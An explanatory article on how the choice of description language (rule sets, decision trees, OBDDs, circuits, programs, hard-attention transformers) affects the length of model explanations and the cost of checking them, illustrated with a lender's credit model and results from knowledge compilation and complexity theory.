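# How the Choice of Description Language Changes the Length of Explanations That Humans Must Check

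## What makes an explanation long, and what does a human have to check?

An explanation of an AI model describes the model's behaviour for people to use. Developers and auditors write explanations as lists of rules, decision trees, logic circuits, computer programs or ordinary English, and the choice affects their length. A behaviour that fits into a few lines of code can need more rules than anyone could print. Length matters because people have to check an explanation before they rely on it, although the longest explanation doesn't always take the most work to check. The subject draws on computational logic, complexity theory and interpretability research, which studies how trained AI models arrive at their outputs.

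Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications based on 20 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, draws a salary, or lives in certain postcodes. An inspector receives a one-page explanation of the model and must decide whether to believe it.

A real dispute of this kind reached the Court of Justice of the European Union after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that the customer must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

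### What the inspector can check

One thing to check is fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as one minus the average error over the data the model meets. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, also uses a worst-case measure, the largest disagreement on any input. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, twenty yes-or-no fields allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different applications. If the explanation gives the wrong answer for 1,000 of them, and all applications are equally likely, its average fidelity is still above 99.9%, but its worst-case error is as large as possible.

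An average can also hide which people the errors affect. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that, on the hospital dataset MIMIC, the fidelity of a decision-tree explanation differed by 8.1% between men and women, while the model's performance differed by only 3.6%.

If the inspector had access to the lender's model, a computer could run both the model and the explanation on all 1,048,576 possible applications and list the disagreements. This soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because each one doubles the number of possible applications. With 300 inputs, there are more than 10^90.

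Suppose the lender also claims that postcode never matters. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives an exact form for this claim. A set of inputs is sufficient for a decision if fixing those inputs at the applicant's values fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. An input is globally redundant if, for every applicant, removing it from any sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. There are 524,288 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and the lender's claim is true if and only if both applications in every pair get the same decision.

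A reader may be able to tell at a glance whether the claim follows from the explanation. If no rule contains the postcode, changing the postcode cannot change what the rules predict. But the claim is about the model, and it carries over from the rules only if the rules and the model agree on every input. The 1,000 errors in the example above could all be refusals based on postcode. The explanation would then leave postcode out and support a false claim, despite scoring above 99.9%.

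Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, measured as an average over the data, and still hide a feature the model uses, because a correlated feature can take its place. If every past applicant from the disfavoured postcodes rented their home and every other past applicant owned theirs, an explanation that replaces "postcode" with "rents" agrees with the model on every past applicant, though it could disagree on a new one. They tested the effect on experts in law and criminal justice with a bail model that relied on race and gender. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw an explanation that left out race and gender and included factors such as earlier time in jail.

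The opposite mistake is also possible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticises the news organisation ProPublica for accusing COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, of depending on race. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, and the fitted model depended on race. This doesn't show that COMPAS does too, because two models can make almost identical predictions from completely different features.

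A human also has to check whether the claim is the right one to test. Suppose a computer has compared all 524,288 pairs and found no difference, which proves that "postcode never matters". Refusals may still fall on the same streets as before, because the other 19 inputs can together reconstruct the postcode. The proof is therefore of little use to an inspector who wants to know which neighbourhoods get credit. That inspector should ask for approval rates by neighbourhood. Checking a claim cannot show whether it was the right claim to check, so people have to make that judgement whatever form the explanation takes.

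Claims also differ in how many inputs they cover. A global claim, such as the postcode claim, covers all inputs. A local claim covers one input or a small region of inputs, such as "for this applicant, the missed payment and the lack of a salary are enough for a refusal". A local claim can still cover many cases. This one covers all 262,144 ways of filling in the other 18 inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani regard local explanations as useful to someone who reviews each decision, and global ones as useful to someone who must validate a model before it runs without human involvement. The lender's inspector therefore needs a global explanation, while the Austrian customer needed a local one.

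### Description length and checking cost

An explanation language is the set of forms that a description of the model's behaviour may take, such as rules, trees, circuits, programs or English. Description length is the size of the written explanation, measured in terms, nodes, gates, lines or bits. Checking effort is the work of establishing that the explanation is true of the model, or that a claim follows from the explanation.

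A very short program can take a very long time to follow by hand. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) study machines with five internal states and two symbols, and write one out in full as `1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`. The first three characters mean that in state A, on reading a 0, the machine writes a 1, moves right and goes to state B. The whole description has 34 characters, but when started on a tape of zeros, the machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. The record of those steps is its trace, and a person who followed it at one step a second, day and night, would need about a year and a half.

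A long trace does not always take long to check, because an argument can sometimes replace the run. Another five-state machine, nicknamed Skelet #1, settles into an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for any computer to follow. Contributors to the same project proved, by reasoning about its behaviour, that it never halts. The project's full proof shows that no five-state machine that halts runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. It covers 181,385,789 machines and fills 27,274 lines of Coq, a language whose software mechanically verifies formal proofs. A reader who trusts Coq has to read only one file of 121 lines, which contains the theorem and its definitions.

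Running a short program may never settle the question. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first that is not. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every such number is a sum of two primes, is false. If the conjecture is true, the program runs for ever, but watching it can never establish this. The lender's inspector does not face this difficulty because the model has finitely many possible inputs and always returns an answer.

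### One behaviour in five languages

The table gives the statement "exactly one of A and B is true" in five explanation languages.

| Language | The statement written out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| DNF (rule set) | (A and not B) or (not A and B) | 2 rules, 4 conditions |
| Decision tree | Test A. If A is true, test B and return the opposite of B. If A is false, test B and return B. | 3 tests, 4 leaves |
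| OBDD | The same three tests, with all branches leading to one shared "true" and one shared "false" | 3 tests, 2 end points |
| Boolean circuit | (A or B) and not (A and B) | 4 gates |
| Program | `return A != B` | 1 line |

A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is a list of rules joined by "or", where each rule is a set of conditions joined by "and". A decision tree tests one condition at a time and branches on the result. An OBDD (ordered binary decision diagram) also branches, but it tests the inputs in a fixed order and stores repeated parts only once. This sharing saves little with two inputs, but for "an odd number of A, B and C are true", the tree needs seven tests and the diagram needs five.

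A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that computes a yes-or-no function, and one gate's output can feed several others. A program can also loop, so the same program can work for any number of inputs. The line `return sum(inputs) == 1` tests whether exactly one input is true, whether there are 2 inputs or 20, whereas the rule set for 20 inputs has 20 rules of 20 conditions each.

The last column of the table mixes units, so its lengths can't be compared directly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) provides a common unit. It treats rule sets and decision diagrams as special forms of one kind of circuit, in which negation is allowed only at the inputs, and measures size by counting the connecting lines. By this measure, the rule set in the table has size 6. The paper calls one language at least as succinct as another if every description in the second has an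 equivalent in the first whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the original. The equivalent description only has to exist, and finding it may be hard. An exponential gap is an extreme failure of this condition, in which descriptions of a family of behaviours grow polynomially in one language and at least exponentially in another.

Darwiche and Marquis also distinguish languages that people can read and write fairly easily from languages that let a machine answer queries quickly. A query is a question about a description, such as "is this output ever produced?" or "which inputs suffice for this decision?". They consider the most powerful languages for machine queries unsuitable for people to interpret directly. An inspector who asks for the format that gives the fastest answers may therefore receive a description they can't read.

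In interpretability research, "circuit" can also mean a subset of a trained network's components and connections that researchers claim produces some behaviour. These components pass numbers to one another and need not act as logic gates. A claim about this kind of circuit is also a claim about the model's internals, while a Boolean circuit can describe the model's inputs and outputs without resembling its internals.

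### The shortest possible description

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual candidate for a measure of length that depends less on the language. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given object and halts. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) requires the program to be in a general-purpose language, one that can implement a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. Rao applies the idea to models by defining the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that returns the function's output on every input.

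The lender's model is, in effect, a table of 1,048,576 answers at one bit each, so its complexity cannot be much more than 1,048,576 bits. It could be far less, but most tables of that size have no short description in any language. This follows from a counting argument in Bédard's notes. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Unless a lending policy is one of these rare exceptions, any short explanation of it must get some applicants wrong.

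No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Bédard proves this by supposing that one could, and using it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a large number B. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about 2 log B bits to specify B, and for large B this total is less than B. The program would therefore print a string that needs more than B bits from fewer than B bits, which is a contradiction. So an inspector has no general method for confirming that an explanation is as short as possible.

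People treat the measure as independent of language because of the invariance theorem. Chater and Vitányi (2018), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, prove it informally with two programming languages. Suppose J(x) is the length of the shortest Java program that produces x, and C(x) is the length of the shortest C++ program that does. Someone can write a translator for Java programs in C++, with length c₁. The translator followed by the shortest Java program for x is a C++ program that produces x, so C(x) ≤ J(x) + c₁. A translator of length c₂ in the other direction gives J(x) ≤ C(x) + c₂. The two lengths therefore differ by at most the larger of c₁ and c₂, which is the same for every x.

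*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected the constant to be hundreds of bits for reasonable languages, not tens of thousands, and thought this small enough to give the text of *War and Peace* a practically unique complexity. Explanations for human readers are much shorter than the novel. One condition on one of the lender's inputs takes about 5.3 bits, 4.3 to pick out the input and 1 for yes or no, so a rule set with ten conditions takes little more than 53 bits. A constant of a few hundred bits would be several times that length. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) makes the same objection for short strings in general, and adds that the constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about one-page explanations, even when both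 languages are general-purpose.

The invariance theorem bounds explanation lengths in only one direction when we compare programs with rule sets. A programmer can write an interpreter for rule sets, so the shortest program is at most a constant longer than the shortest rule set. The reverse bound would require a rule set that interprets programs, which is impossible because a rule set has a fixed list of inputs and no loops or memory. Decision trees and OBDDs have the same limits, as does any single Boolean circuit, which must write out separately each step that a program repeats in a loop. Chater and Vitányi point out that universality is a weak requirement, which even some spreadsheets and word processors meet. The formats that auditors find most readable don't meet it, so exponential gaps between them and programs are consistent with the theorem.

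The theorem does not account for running time either. A 34-character machine has the same length whether it halts after ten steps or after 47 million. An inspector given the shortest program for the lender's model would have to run it, however long that took, to learn the decision on one applicant. To check the postcode claim, the inspector would have to run it on all 524,288 pairs, unless they had some insight into how the program works.

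## How can the same behaviour be short in one language and exponentially long in another?

OBDDs, circuits and programs can compute an intermediate result, such as a count, and reuse it. Rule sets and decision trees can't, so they must list every case separately when a behaviour depends on such a result. Three behaviours simple enough to work out by hand show how much longer this makes the description.

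### An odd number of true inputs

Parity returns "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are true. For 20 inputs, a program can compute it in one line, `return sum(inputs) % 2 == 1`, which counts the true inputs and checks whether dividing that count by 2 leaves a remainder of 1.

A rule set for the same function needs 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. If a rule didn't mention salary, it would match two applications that differ only in that field. One of them would have an odd number of true inputs and the other an even number, so the rule would be wrong about one of them. The same holds for every other input, so each correct rule must mention all 20 and therefore matches exactly one application. Half of the 2^20 possible applications have an odd number of true inputs, and each needs its own rule, which gives 2^19 = 524,288 rules. At 50 rules to a page, they would fill more than 10,000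 pages. Darwiche and Marquis give the count for n inputs as 2^n, twice the exact figure of 2^(n−1), but the growth is exponential either way.

A decision tree is no shorter, because every branch must test all 20 inputs. A branch that skipped one would give the same answer to two applications of opposite parity. The tree therefore has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves.

An OBDD needs only 39 tests. It has one node for the first input and two for each later input. Of those two, one is for paths on which the count so far is odd and the other is for paths on which it is even. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, gives the general size as 2n + 1 nodes for n inputs, including the two end points, or 41 nodes here.

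A circuit is also short. The earlier circuit for "exactly one of A and B is true" has three gates, not counting negations. A second copy can combine the first copy's output with a third input, and so on, so a chain of 19 copies handles 20 inputs with 57 gates.

The numbers used to represent true and false can change the length of a description exponentially. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, study descriptions that give their answer as the sign of a polynomial, a sum of terms that each multiply some of the inputs together. If true is −1 and false is +1, the parity of 20 inputs is the single term x₁x₂…x₂₀, which equals −1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are true. If true is 1 and false is 0, each factor becomes 1 − 2x, and multiplying out the brackets produces 2^20 terms. Chubarian and colleagues cite a proof that every polynomial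 over 0 and 1 whose sign gives parity has exponentially many terms.

### At least 11 of 21 conditions

Suppose instead that the lender approves everyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions. That sentence describes the policy completely, and so does the inequality x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁ ≥ 11. A rule set needs 352,716 rules, which is the number of ways to choose 11 conditions from 21. A rule that approves an applicant who meets exactly 11 conditions must require all 11, because otherwise it would also approve someone who meets only ten. That rule doesn't cover an applicant who meets a different 11, so each set of 11 needs its own rule.

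The smallest decision tree has 705,432 leaves. Its "yes" leaves form a rule set for approvals and its "no" leaves form one for refusals, and each rule set needs at least 352,716 rules.

An OBDD needs just 121 tests. At each test, the rest of the decision depends only on how many conditions the applicant has met and how many they have failed. The decision stays open while both numbers are at most 10, which gives 11 × 11 combinations. Bryant shows that any function that depends only on the number of true inputs has an OBDD whose size grows at most with the square of the number of inputs.

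This saving depends on all conditions counting equally. If they carry different numbers of points, and the lender approves everyone above a certain total, the inequality still needs only one weight per condition, but the diagram may need separate nodes for a great many running totals. Chubarian and colleagues report that such weighted sums require exponentially large OBDDs in the worst case.

### Pairs, and the order of the tests

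Suppose the lender raises a fraud alert when two credit agencies both report the same problem, and there are 20 possible problems. Let xᵢ mean that the first agency reports problem i, and yᵢ that the second agency does. The alert then has 20 rules with two conditions each: x₁ and y₁, or x₂ and y₂, and so on.

Another common format, CNF (conjunctive normal form), reverses the roles of "and" and "or". A CNF is a list of requirements, called clauses, that must all hold, and each clause holds if at least one of its conditions does. The alert needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 clauses in this format. Suppose exactly one agency reports each problem. There should be no alert, so some clause must fail. Adding any one of the 20 missing reports would trigger an alert, so the failed clause must contain all 20 of them. There are 2^20 such cases, and each needs its own clause, because a clause that fails in one case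 contains a report that is present in any other case and therefore holds there.

Rules for when the lender does *not* raise an alert also number 1,048,576, because each rule must name, for every problem, an agency that didn't report it. An inspector could therefore receive 20 rules or more than a million for the same model, depending on which outcome the rules describe.

The size of an OBDD depends on the order of its tests. If the diagram tests x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, it has 42 nodes. If it tests all of the first agency's reports and then all of the second's, it has 2,097,152. Bryant derives both figures from the formulas 2n + 2 and 2^(n+1) for n pairs. He explains the difference by imagining a processor that reads the inputs one at a time. When the pairs arrive together, the processor needs to store only whether a complete pair has appeared and perhaps the previous input. When all the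 x's come first, it has to store every one of them, and 20 bits can take 2^20 values. An OBDD's only memory is its nodes, so it needs a different node for each value.

The diagram becomes about 50,000 times larger if it goes through one agency's file before the other's, which would be a natural choice. In Bryant's experience, a person who understands the problem can usually find a good order, but some functions don't have one. An example is multiplication, which a program can express as `a * b`. Bryant proves that when a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers, at least one output bit needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in every order. This bound is weak, at only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but in Bryant's experiments some outputs already needed more than 100,000 nodes when the numbers were longer than ten bits.

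The table gives the smallest size of each description, except for the larger OBDD that results from a bad order.

| Behaviour | Rule set (DNF) | CNF | Decision tree | OBDD, with end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number of 20 inputs are true | 524,288 rules | 524,288 clauses | 1,048,576 leaves | 41 nodes |
| At least 11 of 21 conditions hold | 352,716 rules | 352,716 clauses | 705,432 leaves | 123 nodes |
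| Some pair out of 20 is both true | 20 rules | 1,048,576 clauses | at least 1,048,596 leaves | 42 or 2,097,152 nodes |
| No pair out of 20 is both true | 1,048,576 rules | 20 clauses | at least 1,048,596 leaves | 42 or 2,097,152 nodes |

OBDDs are short in this table when the order is right, but they aren't always shorter than rule sets. Darwiche and Marquis cite a family of functions that test whether a network of n points contains a particular kind of fully connected group. Rule sets for these functions grow with the cube of n, while OBDDs grow exponentially in every order. So no restricted language is the shortest for every behaviour, and an explanation may be very long only because its author chose an unsuitable language.

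### Ranking the languages

Darwiche and Marquis's test of succinctness can still rank some languages. L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂, written L₁ ≤ L₂, if there is a polynomial p such that every description α in L₂ has an equivalent β in L₁ with |β| ≤ p(|α|). L₁ is strictly more succinct, written L₁ < L₂, if L₁ ≤ L₂ but not L₂ ≤ L₁.

For rule sets to be at least as succinct as OBDDs, the same polynomial must bound the rule set's size in terms of the OBDD's size for every behaviour, so one family of counterexamples is enough to refute the claim. Parity is such a family. With 20 inputs, its OBDD has 39 tests, each of which becomes six connecting lines in a circuit, for a total of 234 lines, while the rule set has 11,010,048. With n inputs, the OBDD has 12n − 6 lines and the rule set has (n + 1)2^(n−1), which grows faster than any polynomial in the OBDD's size.

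Darwiche and Marquis arrange six languages in order, from the most succinct to the least:

DNNF < d-DNNF < FBDD < OBDD < OBDD with a prescribed order < MODS

All six consist of circuits in which negation appears only at the inputs, and each has a further restriction that its predecessor lacks.

| Language | Added restriction |
|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | The parts joined by an "and" have no inputs in common |
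| d-DNNF (deterministic DNNF) | The alternatives joined by an "or" can never be true together |
| FBDD (free binary decision diagram) | Every "or" is a test of one input, and no path tests an input twice |
| OBDD | All paths test the inputs in the same order |
| OBDD with a prescribed order | The order is the same for every behaviour |
| MODS (models) | The description lists every accepted input in full |

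The last two steps follow from the earlier examples. Any order fixed in advance will suit some set of pairs badly, and a full list of accepted inputs for parity has 2^(n−1) entries. The 20 fraud rules are a DNNF because no rule uses the same input twice, but they aren't a d-DNNF because two pairs can be true at once.

Rule sets lie outside this sequence. Every rule set is a DNNF, so DNNF is at least as succinct, but some behaviours have shorter descriptions as rule sets and others as OBDDs. Not every restriction makes descriptions much longer. Requiring all alternatives in an "or" to mention the same inputs lengthens a d-DNNF only polynomially, because its author can add a missing input x with the condition "x or not x", which is always true.

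These restrictions on circuits also correspond to restrictions on search programs. In *The Language of Search*, Huang and Darwiche (2007) consider programs that find every solution of a formula by setting one input to true, then to false, and repeating this with the remaining inputs. They prove that the trace of such a search, drawn as a graph, is itself a circuit equivalent to the formula. The circuit is an OBDD if the program always takes the inputs in the same order, and an FBDD if the order may vary from branch to branch. A formula without a short OBDD therefore has no short trace under any fixed order.

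When Darwiche and Marquis drew up their ranking, two important claims depended on the unproved assumption that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems built on NP, doesn't collapse to one of its lower levels. One claim was that some DNNFs have no short d-DNNF, which is the top step of the sequence. The other was that some CNFs have no short DNNF. A computer can quickly test whether a given clause follows from a DNNF, so if every CNF had a short DNNF, these DNNFs could be prepared in advance and used to solve NP problems quickly, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

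*Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016) proved both claims without the assumption. If two accepted inputs use the same gate in a DNNF, swapping their values for the variables below that gate produces two inputs that are also accepted, because those variables play no other part in the acceptance. The inputs that use the gate therefore form a "rectangle", in which every permitted setting of the variables below the gate can be combined with every permitted setting of the other variables. A DNNF with s gates covers all its accepted inputs with at most s rectangles, so a function that needs exponentially many rectangles has no short DNNF. Bova and colleagues took such functions from communication complexity, which studies how much two people must tell each other to compute a function when each knows only part of the input.

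*A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) had already proved the CNF result by another route. It noted that a related claim, that some rule sets have no short d-DNNF, still depended on the assumption about the polynomial hierarchy. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) later compared a wider range of decision diagrams and DNNFs and reported unconditional separations between all of them, some exponential. Every step from DNNF to MODS is now proved without that assumption, so no new result about the polynomial hierarchy can reverse the order.

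### Transformers as descriptions

All the languages in the ranking describe functions with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, but language models read text of varying length. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) treat a transformer as a description and ask how long an equivalent description would be in other languages. The behaviours they consider are decisions to accept or reject a string of symbols.

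The unique hard-attention transformer is a simplified model that first turns each symbol in a string into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each position scores every available position, using the lists of numbers at both positions, and selects the one with the highest score. Some layers allow only earlier positions or only later ones, and each layer breaks ties by picking either the leftmost or the rightmost candidate. The layer then combines the numbers at the two positions by a linear formula. Other layers replace negative numbers with zero. At the end, the transformer accepts the string if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive. Practical transformers instead use softmax attention, which averages over many positions and gives larger weights to higher scores.

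Networks written as tables of numbers are hard to reason about, so the proofs use a small programming language called B-RASP. Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and showed that it expresses exactly the same behaviours as these transformers. Each line of a B-RASP program assigns true or false to every position in the string. A line can combine the results of earlier lines at the same position with "and", "or" and "not". It can also perform attention by specifying which position to select, what to evaluate there, and what to return if no position qualifies. For example, a line might select the nearest earlier letter and return true if that letter and the current one are an allowed pair, or if there is no earlier letter.

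#### How attention counts

Bergsträßer and colleagues illustrate the method with strings that begin `0000a#0001b#0010c#` and count up in binary to 1111. At each `#`, the program selects the previous `#` and compares the numbers before the two marks. It checks that the later number is one more than the earlier one, meaning that one digit has changed from 0 to 1, all digits to its right have changed from 1 to 0, and the digits to its left are the same. It also checks that the numbers start at 0000 and end at 1111. Any string that passes contains all 16 numbers and so has 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, the string would have about 23 million symbols, but the program would be only modestly longer.

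This gives a string exponentially longer than the program. To gain a second exponential, the construction places many such sequences one after another and treats them as rows of a table. The binary numbers become column labels, running from 0 to 2^N − 1 in each row. From any cell, attention can find the cell directly above by selecting the most recent earlier cell with the same label. The attention score counts how many of the N digits in the two labels agree, so cells with the same label score highest, and ties go to the latest one. The transformer can therefore compare every row with the row above it, even though each row has 2^N cells and each label has only N digits.

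A row of that length can hold a very large number. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the rows to record the successive steps of a Turing machine that counts up by one from 0 to the largest number with 2^n binary digits. The transformer accepts only a complete and correct record, so the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) rows. This is 65,536 rows for n = 4, about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and more than 10^308 for n = 10. The transformer's size grows only polynomially in n.

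#### Why the other descriptions are longer

The lower bounds all follow from the length of this shortest accepted string. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If it enters the same state twice on the way to accepting a string, removing the symbols in between gives a shorter string that it also accepts. An automaton with s states that accepts at least one string must therefore accept some string of fewer than s symbols. An automaton that matches the transformer needs more than 2^(2^n) states, which is doubly exponential in n. For n = 20, 2^(2^n) has 315,653 decimal digits.

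A recurrent neural network also reads one symbol at a time, and passes a list of D numbers from each step to the next. If each number has k bits, the network is equivalent to an automaton with at most 2^(kD) states. So kD must be greater than 2^n, which means more than a million bits of memory for n = 20. The same bound applies to state-space models, a newer family of networks that also pass a fixed amount of information forward.

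Linear temporal logic describes strings with formulas about what comes before or after each position. Its main operators are "since" and "until", and it can state, for example, that every b comes directly after an a. A formula of size m has an equivalent automaton with at most exponentially many states in m. If the automaton accepts any string, it accepts one of length at most exponential in m. A formula must therefore have size exponential in n to require a string with 2^(2^n) rows.

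Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the gaps get no worse than this. Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent temporal formula that is at most exponentially larger, whereas the best earlier translation, by Yang and colleagues, was doubly exponential. Every number in the transformer's computation has a polynomial number of bits, whatever the length of the input, so each layer can produce at most exponentially many different lists of numbers. For each possible list, the translation writes a formula that is true at exactly the positions where that list appears. For an attention layer, the formula states that some position has a suitable list, that no available position has a higher score, and that no position with an equal score would win the tie. Turning the formula into an automaton adds another exponential, so the total increase matches the doubly exponential lower bound.

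In the opposite direction, every temporal formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger. Transformers of this kind are therefore strictly more succinct than temporal logic, in the same sense as in Darwiche and Marquis's ranking. Automata are harder to compare with these transformers, because some automata have no equivalent transformer. For example, an automaton with two states can decide whether a string of a's has even length. Temporal logic can't express this property for strings of every length, so no hard-attention transformer can either, however large it is. Because these transformers are so succinct, even deciding whether one accepts any string at all can take an exponential amount of memory.

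### Worst cases and trained networks

Proving an exponential gap requires only one family of behaviours that is short in one language and exponentially long in another. The theorem about transformers therefore shows only that some transformers have no short temporal formula, and it would hold even if almost every trained transformer had one. The upper bound applies to every transformer in the model, but it only guarantees a formula of at most exponential size, which could be far too long to write down.

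Bergsträßer and colleagues built their transformers by hand to run enormous counters, which is unusual for a network. They leave open whether training can produce such succinct transformers, and describe the existing evidence as mixed. They also leave the succinctness of softmax transformers to future work, so the exact gaps may differ for the attention that practical models use.

Some theorems cover typical functions, but not typical trained networks. *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (de Colnet, Laarman and Lee, 2026) cites a counting argument that almost all functions of n yes-or-no inputs have OBDDs of exponential size. The functions that small networks compute are far from typical, because a network is already a fairly short description of its own behaviour. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 32,000 bits to write down, plus a little for its layout, whereas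 most functions of 20 inputs need about a million bits in any language.

De Colnet and colleagues study random CNFs in which every clause has two conditions. They prove that, when the number of variables is large, the size of the OBDD depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. If the ratio is below 1/2, the formula almost always has an OBDD of polynomial size. Between 1/2 and 1, it almost always needs one of exponential size. Above 1, the clauses almost always contradict each other, so the OBDD is a single node that returns "false".

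The diagrams in the middle range are long for the same reason as the badly ordered diagram in the fraud example. Whatever order such a diagram uses, at some point many clauses have one variable tested and the other untested, and the diagram needs separate nodes for the different combinations of earlier answers. A better order fixes this for the fraud rules, but no order does for most random formulas in the middle range. So an exponential gap can be normal for one collection of behaviours and absent from a very similar one. Trained networks are not random formulas, and finding out how often they have short descriptions requires measuring the networks themselves.

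## Is a shorter explanation easier to check?

A shorter explanation takes less time to read, but it can take far longer to check. Checking a claim such as "postcode never matters" requires working out how all the parts of a description act together, and with a compact description, a computer may have to work through exponentially many combinations. Some longer formats avoid this because the writer has already worked through the combinations, but others are no easier to check.

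### Seven questions about a lending policy

Besides ranking languages by succinctness, Darwiche and Marquis record which queries a computer can answer quickly in each one. The table gives the results for four languages, with an example of each query from the lender. "Fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with the description's size. "Slow" means no fast method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to verify is also quick to solve. Most complexity theorists think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

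| Question | Query | Rule set (DNF) | OBDD | d-DNNF | General circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy approve anyone? | Consistency | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Does it approve everyone? | Validity | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Does every approved applicant have a salary or a guarantor? | Clausal entailment | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Do a salary and a clean payment record guarantee approval? | Implicant | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow |
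| Do this year's and last year's policies make the same decisions? | Equivalence | Slow | Fast | Unknown | Slow |
| Does this year's policy approve everyone whom last year's approved? | Sentential entailment | Slow | Fast if both use the same order | Slow | Slow |
| How many possible applications does it approve? | Model counting | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow |

A computer can quickly answer questions about a rule set when it can check each rule separately. For example, it can tell whether every approved applicant has a salary or a guarantor by checking whether every approval rule includes one of those two conditions. Other questions depend on several rules at once. Suppose one rule approves homeowners with a salary and a clean payment record, and another approves people with a salary and a clean payment record who don't own a home. Together, these rules guarantee approval for anyone with a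 salary and a clean payment record, although neither rule shows this on its own. In a long list, such a guarantee can depend on hundreds of rules.

Overlaps between rules make it hard to count the cases that trigger an alert. The fraud alert from the previous section has 20 rules over 40 inputs, and each rule covers 2^38 cases. Adding these up gives five times the number of cases that exist, because many cases match several rules. The correct total is 2^40 − 3^20, or about 1.096 trillion, which we get by subtracting the cases without an alert, where each of the 20 problems has three possible combinations of reports. This shortcut works only because the 20 rules have no inputs in common. In an OBDD, every case follows exactly one path, so a computer can count by working back from the end points and visiting each of the 42 nodes once.

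A general circuit is the most succinct of the four formats, but all seven queries are slow for it. The restrictions that turn it into a d-DNNF make five of the queries fast but the descriptions longer. Darwiche and Marquis left open whether d-DNNFs have a fast equivalence test, though they cite a fast randomised one. Longer descriptions don't always make more queries fast. Rule sets can be exponentially longer than DNNFs, yet no query in the table is fast for rule sets and slow for DNNFs.

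"Fast" is also relative to the size of the description. To check a claim about the parity of 20 inputs, a computer could run the 57-gate circuit on all 1,048,576 possible inputs or go through the decision tree's 1,048,576 leaves. The tree saves little work for a single query because it has one leaf for every possible input. Darwiche and Marquis think of the conversion to a longer format as work that a computer does once, in advance, to make many later queries quick. The conversion is therefore more useful to an inspector who has many questions. For parity, the OBDD is the best choice because it is both short and fast to query.

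### Why decision trees do well

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, applied the same approach to classifiers trained on data. They chose nine queries, three about explaining a decision and six about verifying the model as a whole.

| Purpose | Question in the lender's terms |
|---|---|
| Explanation | What is the smallest number of this applicant's "yes" answers that preserves the decision if all the others become "no"? |
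| Explanation | Which of this applicant's answers guarantee the decision, with none to spare? |
| Explanation | What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? |
| Verification | How many possible applications does the model approve? |
| Verification | Which applications are they? |
| Verification | Does every approved applicant have a salary? |
| Verification | Is the postcode irrelevant? |
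| Verification | Can a higher income ever turn an approval into a refusal? |
| Verification | How much can an approved application differ from a typical one? |

All nine queries are tractable for decision trees, meaning a fast method exists for each. If the answer is a list that may be exponentially long, the method must produce each item after only a polynomial delay. All nine are NP-hard for the other six families, so none of those families has a fast method for any of the queries unless P = NP. The six are rule sets, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network with yes-or-no inputs. A decision list applies the first rule that matches. A random forest takes the majority vote of many trees, and boosted trees use weighted votes.

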